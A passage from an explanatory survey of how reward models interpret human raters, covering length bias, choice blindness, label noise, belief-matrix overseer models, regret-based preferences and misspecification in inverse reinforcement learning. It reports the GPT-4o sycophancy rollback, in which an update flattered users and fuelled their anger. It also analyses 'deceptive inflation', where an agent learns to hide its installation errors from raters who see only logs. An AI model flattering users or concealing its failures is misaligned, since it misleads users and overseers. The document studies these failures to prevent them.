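| True advantage of A | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Undeserved bonus per 100 words | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Undeserved bonus for B | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Advantage of A as raters perceive it | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds for any attribute of an answer and any number of votes. If every rater's bias towards the attribute rises by some amount and the reward for the attribute falls by the same amount, every predicted vote stays the same. If enough raters judged the same pairs, the votes show how the raters differ, for example that one gives 0.3 more per 100 words than another. But they don't show the average bias, which is what reaches the trained model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a more extreme result, that if the bias can differ from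 pair to pair, any set of underlying values can reproduce the votes exactly.

Experiments on length have the same difficulty. In the data behind *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and human judges chose the longer output 66.9% of the time. The researchers therefore had a model write new versions in which the weaker output was longer, and collected 300 more judgements. They concluded that they still could not isolate length bias, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis and rewriting a text may change its quality in other ways.

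Separating raters' bias toward length from their judgement of quality requires information beyond their votes. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares short and wordy versions of the same correct solution to school mathematics problems. Because the right answers are known, a reward model that prefers a wrong answer for its wordiness is clearly at fault. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgements from raters known to be unbiased. Without such outside information, someone has to decide how much credit length deserves, which they call a normative decision.

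Their method makes that decision visible. It adds a parameter to the loss for the raters' bias towards a named attribute, either one shared by all raters or one for each. By default, it assumes that the language model had about the right level of the attribute before training on the votes. On MultiPref, this removed about half of the added length. The parameter is a very small explicit model of the overseer inside a black-box method, and an auditor can read its value and dispute it. But the method covers only named attributes, so any other bias still ends up in the reward.

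### A Bayesian reward model is not a model of the rater

Although the explicit approach infers rewards with Bayes' rule, a "Bayesian reward model" is usually not a version of it. The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model of Duan and colleagues describes each answer by a list of non-negative factors and computes the reward as their weighted sum, using the same weights for all answers. The factors and weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, with priors that favour small values, so the model can represent uncertainty about an answer's reward. It then converts rewards to votes with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, which has no term for the rater.

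In the length example, such a model would start out uncertain whether A or B was better. As votes came in, its posterior would narrow around −0.3, leaving it confident in the wrong answer. The model assumes that the votes follow the reward, so its uncertainty covers only which reward best explains them, not whether that assumption is true.

The method can still reduce bias. On a test set whose worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for a standard reward model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one. The improvement comes from priors that push the weights of many factors towards zero. Those priors don't distinguish a factor for length from a factor for accuracy, so a bias that predicts the votes well enough can remain.

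A Bayesian method can also model the rater. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), for example, estimates each rater's quality together with the items' scores. An auditor can check whether a method models the rater by looking for a term in its formula that describes the rater.

### When the preference itself is unstable

The discussion so far has assumed that raters have firm preferences, even if biased ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this assumption with choice blindness, a psychology technique in which the experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose and asks them to explain the choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that said they had selected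 it.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. In 21% of the swapped trials, participants wrote a reason that fitted the answer they had rejected. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which says Lucifer is a planet, for being specific and accurate.

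Ordinary labelling records the click, and the swap came after it, so it doesn't follow that 91% of preference labels are meaningless. The page also showed one answer with nothing to compare it to. In another 35% of the swapped trials, the written reason matched the participant's original choice, so some of the preference remained. It is more worrying that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%.

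In a separate experiment, Wu measured what unreliable labels do to a reward model. The data was HH-RLHF, a public set of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs, trained two sizes of reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, and tested them on pairs with the original labels. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs ranked correctly, hardly moved until the corruption was extreme. For the smaller model:

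| Training labels swapped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently than with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The Bradley-Terry model explains much of this. If A really wins 73% of comparisons and 20% of the labels are swapped at random, A wins 64% of the recorded comparisons. The inferred gap falls from 1.0 to about 0.57, but A stays ahead. Random swaps act much like a lower β, shrinking the gaps but preserving the order, which is all that accuracy measures. The halved gap therefore matters less than the last column. With 10% of the labels swapped, the reward model's ranking reversed on one test pair in nine, but its accuracy barely changed because nearly as many rankings went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

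Raters' mistakes are unlikely to be random. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, where people are most likely to be unsure, the signal nearly disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. An auditor who knows only the overall error rate therefore can't tell how much harm the errors did.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the reward model trained on clean labels. The model trained with half its labels swapped picked answers that were no better than random ones. Its own scores for its picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from, because adding answers can never lower the highest score. Developers who watch only that score will see an improvement whether or not the answers get better. The reward models were small and Wu did not run full reinforcement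 learning, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial systems.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the cause in unusual detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added another signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

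OpenAI treated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as evidence of quality, reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is often true, but people also press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, so the new signal rewarded agreement along with quality. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

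The buttons were probably not the only cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish the new signal's weight or formula, so outsiders can't work out how much the buttons contributed.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards sycophancy is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. Someone who holds a false belief will tend to favour the answer that matches it, whereas an independent rater may not hold the belief. Feedback from users who press buttons in their own conversations might therefore be especially prone to sycophancy, because they are always rating replies to their own prompts. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly.

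The checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

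Training a reward model on thumbs-up ratings assumes that users press thumbs-up when an answer has served them well. Stating this assumption explicitly lets developers test it before training, for instance by showing users pleasant answers that are known to be wrong and counting how many get a thumbs-up.

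## Modelling what the overseer saw, believed and compared

The standard loss treats each vote as a judgement of everything the AI system did, but raters often see only part of it. When ChatGPT searches the web, users rate the reply without seeing what it read there. Someone checking a coding agent may see only a log of its work. Lang, Foote and colleagues propose an explicit overseer model for such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), keeping the Boltzmann choice rule and adding a description of what the rater thinks happened.

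### What the rater saw

The description is a table called the belief matrix, or B. It has a row for each thing the rater might observe and a column for each sequence of events that could have taken place. The entry B(sequence | observation) is the probability that the rater gives to the sequence after seeing the observation. If G is the return of a sequence, meaning its total reward, the rater values an observation at

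value(observation) = [sum of B(sequence | observation) × G(sequence) over all the sequences]

and the Boltzmann rule applies to these values.

Standard training leaves B out. The reward model receives the full sequence, and the loss is calculated as if the rater had seen it too. With unlimited votes, the reward model learns to give each sequence the value of the observation it produces. Reinforcement learning then makes the system's behaviour look as good as possible to a rater with these beliefs, regardless of its true value.

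In one of the paper's examples, an agent must install the driver for a graphics chip and then CUDA, software that lets other programs use the chip. Installing the driver adds 1 to the return. Installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress the error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 because the user would rather know about it. The rater reads just the log. If only the driver installation appears there, the agent either stopped at that point, for a return of 1, or hid a failed CUDA installation, for a return of −5. A rater who finds these equally likely values the log at −2. The same rater would give a log with a visible failure −4, so hiding the failure raises the agent's rating by 2 points.

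Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An attempt with the errors visible is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. An attempt with the errors hidden is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0, but the rater values it at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so standard training teaches the agent to hide its errors. The table also shows a second case, in which CUDA rarely works and the rater is much more suspicious. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure after seeing a short log.

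| After installing the driver, the agent | True value (CUDA works 50% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 50%) | True value (CUDA works 10% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

More suspicion would help in the first case, because the agent does better by leaving the errors visible once the rater's suspicion passes 5/6. But when CUDA works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver, and a suspicious rater suspects that the short log hides something. Training then favours a visible attempt that will probably fail, because the rater can see from its log that the agent hid nothing.

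Lang and colleagues name these two failures and define them by comparison with the truly best behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the system's behaviour by more, on average, than they would overestimate the best behaviour, and the system's behaviour looks better as a result. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the system's behaviour by less, on average, than they would underestimate the best behaviour, but its true value is lower because the system has sacrificed too much to make a good impression. Neither definition requires intent. If each sequence always produces the same observation, and none of the truly best behaviours also looks best to the rater, standard training with unlimited votes must lead to at least one of the two failures. The proof also covers direct preference optimization.

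### When knowing the beliefs is enough

If developers know B, they can include it in the loss, so that the reward model predicts votes from what the rater believed rather than what happened. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of two installation tasks, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they had set. Standard training led to the wrong behaviour in all four versions. Training with B led to the right behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

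The remaining failure was the first case in the table, where the agent still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the rater considers the two possibilities equally likely, the votes depend only on the average of their returns. The true return is 11 in both cases, but returns of 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off have the same average and so predict the same votes. An agent trained on those returns would always suppress error messages.

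In the other task, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The installer reports only failures by default, so a short log means either that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried. Suppose the rater thinks a quiet success is 10% likely and values the short log at 0.5 more than Python alone. As before, this value is an average over the two possibilities. However, a return is a sum of rewards for separate steps, and the steps for stopping early also occur in sequences where the log makes clear what the agent did. We can infer from those sequences that stopping adds nothing, so a quiet success must add 0.5/0.1 = 5. In this task, the votes and B together determine the return completely.

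In general, if a return function averages to zero in every row of B, adding it to the true return changes no votes. If any such nonzero function can be written as a sum of rewards for individual states, even unlimited votes leave the true return ambiguous. Otherwise, they determine it up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. In the CUDA task, one such function assigns +10 to success with errors off and -10 to success with errors on.

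Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in B causes only a limited error in the inferred return, although the limit loosens as B gets closer to being ambiguous. They also construct an ambiguous case in which, even with a correct B, some of the returns that fit the votes lead to worse behaviour than standard training does.

The belief matrix B would be harder to determine for real raters. In the CUDA task, which has five possible logs and eight possible sequences, B contains only a few unknown numbers. An auditor could ask raters what they infer from a short log and compare their answers with the level of suspicion assumed in the model. A real coding session has far more possible sequences than anyone could list, and people don't hold probabilities over complete sequences. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling beliefs about the features that matter to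 the rater, or avoiding the problem by paying for some judgements in which raters see everything.

### Belief models that need not be exact

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) models behaviour, and the rater's beliefs about it, in terms of features. Each piece of behaviour contains some amount of every feature, and the amounts the rater believes are present after seeing an observation may differ from the true ones. The rater's values are a list of weights, one per feature. The true return is the sum of the true amounts, each multiplied by its feature's weight, and the rating is the same weighted sum of the believed amounts.

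They illustrate the benefit with a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters sometimes approved when the hand was only hovering between the camera and the ball. If researchers know that these raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can count the approval in favour of grasping rather than hovering.

Another of their examples concerns security flaws in code. For illustration, suppose an evaluator gives 3 points for working code and takes off 10 for a flaw. Two working programs both contain a flaw, but the evaluator notices only one of them, so the scores are 3 and −7. If the belief model records what the evaluator noticed, the system can infer the weight of −10 from the difference between the scores and apply it to both programs, so the evaluator's mistake does no harm. But if the evaluator had missed both flaws, the weight would not have affected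 either score, and a reward that gives points for security flaws would fit the scores just as well.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves only one possible return. This holds whenever the features of every possible behaviour can be formed by scaling and adding the features that raters believed they saw. A complete model can need very little data. In an example about children's stories with four relevant features, four exact ratings recover the weight a child gives each feature. If we already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three ratings are enough.

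#### Covering the true model

In practice, nobody has a list of the features a rater uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute belief model would be good enough. The substitute covers the true model if, for any values the person might have, some setting of the substitute's weights gives the same return for every behaviour and the same feedback for every observation as the true model. If the substitute is also complete, any weights that reproduce the person's feedback give the correct return, even though the true model is unknown.

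A small example shows why both conditions matter. A hand moves around a grid of four squares and can press a button. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell the upper squares from the lower ones, but doesn't care which way up the scene is. A researcher who doesn't know about this indifference can give each arrangement of hand and button its own reward for pressing. This covers the evaluator's model because it can express anything the evaluator might want. However, it also allows a reward of +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image, which the evaluator's feedback could never rule out. Requiring mirrored scenes to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity. A richer substitute is more likely to cover the true model, but it needs more feedback or prior knowledge to be complete.

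For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activity of a large AI model as the list of features. Interpretability research has found that many human concepts correspond to directions in this activity, so a weighted sum of these features might express what the rater cares about. Developers would first run the model on what the rater saw and fit a linear layer that predicts the ratings from the model's internal activity. They would then run the model on the full behaviour, apply the same layer, and use the output as the reward.

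This works only if the network misinterprets the observations in the same way as the rater. When the rater lacks information, it may be enough to limit the network's training inputs to what the rater saw. The procedure is otherwise close to ordinary reward-model training. When the rater has the information but can't understand it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting or fine-tuning the network to imitate how a typical evaluator thinks, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe this as the most speculative part of the proposal. A network told to imitate a person who missed a flaw may still represent the flaw internally, which would make the fitted weights wrong.

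The method also needs raters to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time, which developers could check by planting known flaws. The main theory assumes exact numerical ratings. If raters give comparisons instead, its guarantee no longer holds for the internal activity of ordinary networks. The proposal is preliminary and includes no experiments. It would also be much less readable than a belief matrix, since an auditor can't dispute a belief that exists only as activity in a network.

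### What raters compare

All these models assume that raters add up the reward in what they saw or think they saw. This is the usual assumption, known as partial return, and it works well enough for a single finished answer. But a clip of a robot or a stretch of an agent's work often stops partway through a task, and raters may care about where the work is heading. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people instead judge such clips by regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available.

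partial return = [sum of r(t) over the steps t of the clip]

regret = [sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps of the clip]

V\*(s) is the highest expected future reward from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the highest expected future reward after taking action a in that state. Each term in the regret is therefore the expected reward lost by a decision, which is zero for a best decision. Either quantity can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry model, with a minus sign before regret because less regret is better.

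Partial-return and regret models can predict opposite preferences. Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination. Each move costs 1, a coin is worth 1, and arriving is worth 50. In clip A, the van drives three squares towards the destination. In clip B, it drives three squares directly away and picks up a coin. The partial returns are −3 and −2, so a partial-return model predicts that 73% of people will prefer B. From the start, the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. After clip A it is still 44, but after clip B it drops to 39. The regrets are therefore 0 and 5, and a regret model predicts that 99% of people will prefer A.

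Knox and colleagues also proved that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret determines a reward function equivalent to the person's own, whereas preferences based on partial return don't in several settings. One problem is that a constant can be added to the reward for every step. If all clips last three steps, raising the reward of each step by 2 adds 6 to every clip and changes no predicted vote. But moving now earns the van 1 instead of costing it 1, so it would do best to drive around forever. Adding a constant to the score of every finished answer doesn't cause this problem.

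#### Evidence from human raters

Knox and colleagues found in their own human data that regret predicted people's preferences better and led to rewards that produced better behaviour. Several of the same researchers later gave further figures in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026). Participants learned the rewards in a delivery game like the one above, or in a similar game set in space, and then judged pairs of short paths. Four control groups, totalling 71 people, played versions without chance elements and received no guidance on how to judge.

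| Control group | Choices that partial return predicts | Choices that regret predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery game, 42 people | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Delivery game, 10 people | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Delivery game, 9 people | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Space game, 10 people | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Regret predicted choices most accurately in every group, though it still mispredicted between a quarter and nearly half of them. Partial return, the usual assumption, did only slightly better than chance in most groups. But these participants could see the whole map and knew what everything was worth. The regret model assumes that the rater knows the best available decision, and someone judging an agent's work in an unfamiliar field may not. Regret is also harder to compute, because every change to the candidate reward also changes V\* and Q\*.

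Most language models learn from votes on single responses, where the two models make nearly the same predictions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the difference to matter more as developers train language models on longer sequences of decisions.

### Teaching raters to fit the model

Developers can also change how raters answer instead of changing the overseer model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in five experiments, each with a control group. Because the participants had learned the true rewards, the researchers could work out which choice followed from each rule.

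| What participants received | Target rule | Choices that fit the rule, control group | Choices that fit the rule, influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant number on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training in the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
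| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| A reworded question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| A reworded question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing each path's partial return or regret on screen had a large effect on participants' choices, even though nobody told them to use the number. Rewards learned from these choices also led to near-optimal driving more often. Developers can't do this in practice, because computing the number requires the reward they are trying to learn.

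Training is more practical. Participants learned to calculate either regret or partial return, studied a worked example and practised with feedback on whether their choice was right. They also answered a matching question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the training and the question. Both groups' choices moved towards the rule they had been taught. Training in regret also improved the learned rewards, but training in partial return made them worse, probably because of the constant that partial return can't detect. The random paths included too few pairs in which one path ended early. When the researchers added 50 such pairs with computer-generated labels, the rewards learned from partial return improved.

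When participants learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged paths in the space game, only the partial-return training changed their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game was too tiring. People in the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating (2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2). They also had less room to improve, because the control group already followed regret fairly closely. The learned rewards still improved with both kinds of training.

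The easiest intervention was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices towards partial return by about ten percentage points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not move choices towards regret. But the learned rewards improved slightly with both questions.

The last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, which separates a good decision from a lucky one. Buying a lottery ticket can be a poor decision even if the ticket wins. Regret measures the quality of the decision, while the paper's third rule, change in expected return, measures the result. This rule adds the rewards in the clip to V\* at the clip's end and subtracts V\* at its start. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to use this third rule,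 but its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability each model gave to the choices, showed that the question had significantly shifted people towards regret instead, so wording clearly affects votes in ways that are hard to predict.

Apart from the on-screen experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests counted each choice as a data point, so ten people supplied nearly 500, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also excluded many participants who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, including 33 of the 60 people in the first question experiment. Paid raters with less screening might respond differently.

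#### Measuring preferences or shaping them

Teaching raters a rule may change the preferences that developers are trying to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how a person turns their underlying reward into votes, not the reward itself. That is plausible in their experiments, where the game fixed the value of a coin at 1 regardless of what participants preferred. They also argue that participants hadn't just learned the game better, since each influenced group fitted its own rule best instead of fitting both rules better. It would be much harder to show that the underlying reward is unchanged when raters bring their own values, because there is no separate record of those values to check the votes against.

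The participants' opinions of the rules they were taught give some reason for concern. People trained in regret rated their agreement at 6.3 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), but people trained in partial return rated theirs at 4.2. The partial-return group had learned not to choose a path just because it might lead to a higher score later, and many of them evidently thought that a possible higher score should count.

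A system that has learned the reward for each step can calculate where a path leads, so ignoring the future doesn't have to distort the result. The greater danger is that raters who disagree with a rule because it leaves out something they value will learn from the training to leave it out too.

But no way of asking is completely neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, and they compare collecting preferences to designing a survey. A developer who just asks "Which do you prefer?" also relies on raters to decide what the question means.

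An auditor can at least read and dispute written instructions, but giving them to raters makes it harder to test whether the model describes how people judge. A good fit to raters' choices is evidence that it does if the raters are untrained, but may show only that they followed the rule in the instructions if they have learned it. The auditor would therefore also have to ask trained raters whether they agree with the verdicts the rule produces.

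## What goes wrong when the model of the overseer is wrong

People misjudge odds, overlook options and act differently with practice, and no overseer model captures all of this. Any difference between the assumed model and how a person really produces feedback is called misspecification. It can be harmless, but it can also make a system infer the opposite of what the person wants. Learning the overseer model from the same behaviour as the reward doesn't solve the problem, because behaviour doesn't contain enough information to determine both.

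### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person using two unknowns, a reward (what they want) and a planner (how they turn wants into actions). It assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. The observer only has to work out which planner and reward produce the behaviour.

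Suppose someone walks home by the shortest route every evening. They might want to be at home and plan well, or they might want to stay away and plan so perversely that they always do what serves them worst. Both explanations predict the same route. In general, if a planner p with a reward R produces some behaviour, so does the planner −p with the reward −R, where −p treats any reward as p would treat its negative, so the two minus signs cancel. The Boltzmann choice rule also gives the same choice probabilities if β and every reward switch sign.

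Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An observer could say that a person wants nothing and follows fixed habits, or that they always want to do exactly what they do and have never made a mistake.

These explanations sound contrived, and the usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The fixed-habits explanation adds only a few lines to that program. A believable explanation needs a longer program because it must specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected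 what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A preference for short programs would therefore favour fixed habits. It would also barely distinguish the believable explanation from its reverse, because the reverse adds only two minus signs to the program.

The argument has a gap because program length depends on the programming language, and the claim that the believable explanation is longer is a conjecture supported by examples. The reversed explanation doesn't depend on that conjecture, however, and is the more worrying of the two.

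The ambiguity also arises in everyday life. If somebody buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, the purchase doesn't show whether they now want the product or the advert overrode what they want.

People nevertheless regularly judge each other's mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they can't be learned from observation alone. One example is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which makes β positive and rules out the reversed explanation. Specifying the whole planner, as the Boltzmann rule does, also avoids the problem, but it treats systematic mistakes as random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weaker assumptions would be enough to learn the rest from data.

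Another way around this problem is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. Two opposite rewards could explain her call. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win. If we could read Alice's reasoning as a program and trust the labels on its variables, we could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. We can't yet do either with a human brain.

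Some experiments, such as the calibration of β by Ghosal and colleagues, assign participants a reward, which supplies information that observed behaviour alone cannot. These experiments also rest on a normative assumption, that participants really adopt the assigned goal. Observed behaviour cannot confirm or refute such assumptions, so they must be written down where an auditor can find them.

### Which errors each model tolerates

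Most systems assume a planner and accept that it will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard planners can absorb. Let f be the assumed model, g the real process and R\* the person's reward. With unlimited data, the system settles on some reward R that would produce the observed behaviour if the assumed model were true:

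f(R) = g(R\*)

The model f tolerates the real process g if every such R is equivalent to R\*. In addition, f must recover an equivalent reward when it is correct, and g must never produce behaviour that is impossible under f. Two rewards are weakly equivalent if the same behaviour is best under both, and strongly equivalent if they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. The strong version matters when a system can't reach the best behaviour.

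| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None (it can't recover the ranking even when it is correct) |
| Boltzmann choice rule | Any pattern of mistakes in which the best action is still the likeliest | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on variety |

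A system that assumes optimal behaviour takes every action as proof of what is best, so a single habitual slip changes the reward. The Boltzmann rule is much more forgiving. The person's mistakes can follow a quite different pattern, as long as they take the best action most often in every situation and sometimes take each of the others. The full ranking is harder to preserve because it depends on how much worse the inferior options are, and the system infers this from how often the person chooses them. (Maximum causal entropy, the third standard model, describes someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for varying their actions.)

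None of the three is robust to a wrong discount rate, which is how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Suppose somebody who counts next year's money at 91% of its value can borrow 900 now and repay 1,000 next year. The loan would leave them 10 worse off, so they tend to refuse it. A system that assumes 90% calculates that the loan breaks even, so it can explain the refusals only by a separate dislike of borrowing, worth 10. If the loan were a hundred times larger, this imaginary dislike would be worth 1,000 and might outweigh everything else the person cares about.

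The models are also not robust to errors in the world dynamics, meaning what each action can lead to and how likely each outcome is. A small error in the probability of a rare outcome has a large effect if the outcome matters enough.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023. It replaces the yes-or-no test of equivalence with a distance, which is 0 if two rewards rank all behaviour in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites. For any error in the discount rate or the dynamics, however small, the distance can reach about 0.5, where the two rewards are largely unrelated, though a wrong β remains harmless.

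Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can produce a distance of almost 1. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance ignores the strength of a preference. If someone chooses A over B 50.1% of the time and we record 49.9%, we infer the opposite preference. The distance counts this as a complete reversal, even though with β = 1 the person values A only 0.004 more than B. They acknowledge that their distance is strict and that weaker guarantees might be possible with another.

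The results on the discount rate and the dynamics also allow the person to have any reward. If we knew that the reward depended on a single event, there would be no large rewards to cancel each other, and a wrong discount rate might do no harm. But the person's reward would have to actually take that form. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues work on the subject.

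### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the overseer model by its divergence from the person's real choice probabilities. The divergence is zero if the two match, and 0.5 if the person chooses each of two options half the time but the model gives one of them 90%. They infer the reward by maximum likelihood, which picks the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable.

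Their first result is negative. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities are as close as we like to the model's, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. In their example, somebody sets a dial between 0 and 1, and we observe a single setting of 1. The Boltzmann model infers that they like high settings, but they actually like low ones and hugely overvalue a tiny region around 1. If that region is a trillionth of the dial wide and they overweight it a billionfold, they land in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model is almost right about their choices overall but wrong about the one we observed.

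The second result limits the damage under a condition:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The condition, strong log-concavity, requires that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. An action that has started to become less likely as the parameter rises therefore can't become more likely again. For example, somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the squared error averages at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of 0.2. To halve the limit on the error, we would have to cut the divergence to a quarter, because the divergence limits the squared error.

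Ordinary behaviour can break the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The two results are compatible because they concern different people and different data. The quirk about the dial makes the probability of one setting jump as the reward changes, which violates the condition. The negative result also assumes fixed data and a person constructed to fit them, whereas the limit averages over the data that a person would typically produce. Most of the time the person with the dial would choose other settings, and those choices would reveal their preference for low ones.

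The limit doesn't contradict the results on discount rates either. Hong and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that only one reward function fits the data best. These assumptions exclude the worst cases, which depend on huge rewards that cancel each other out. Skalse and Abate object that many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds. They also point out that the plain distance between reward functions can mislead, since two tiny ones can be very close and still be opposites.

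Hong and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the divergence that a wrong discount rate can cause, but it is too loose to be very reassuring. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, an assumed rate of 0.98 and a true rate of 0.97, it allows a divergence of more than 600.

Their experiments are better evidence. In three grid worlds, simulated people walked towards a goal past lava, with a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted, but the system assumed they had neither bias. As the bias got stronger, the divergence and the error in the inferred reward increased, though the error grew gradually. The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, both for players who misjudged the engines and for players who were still learning.

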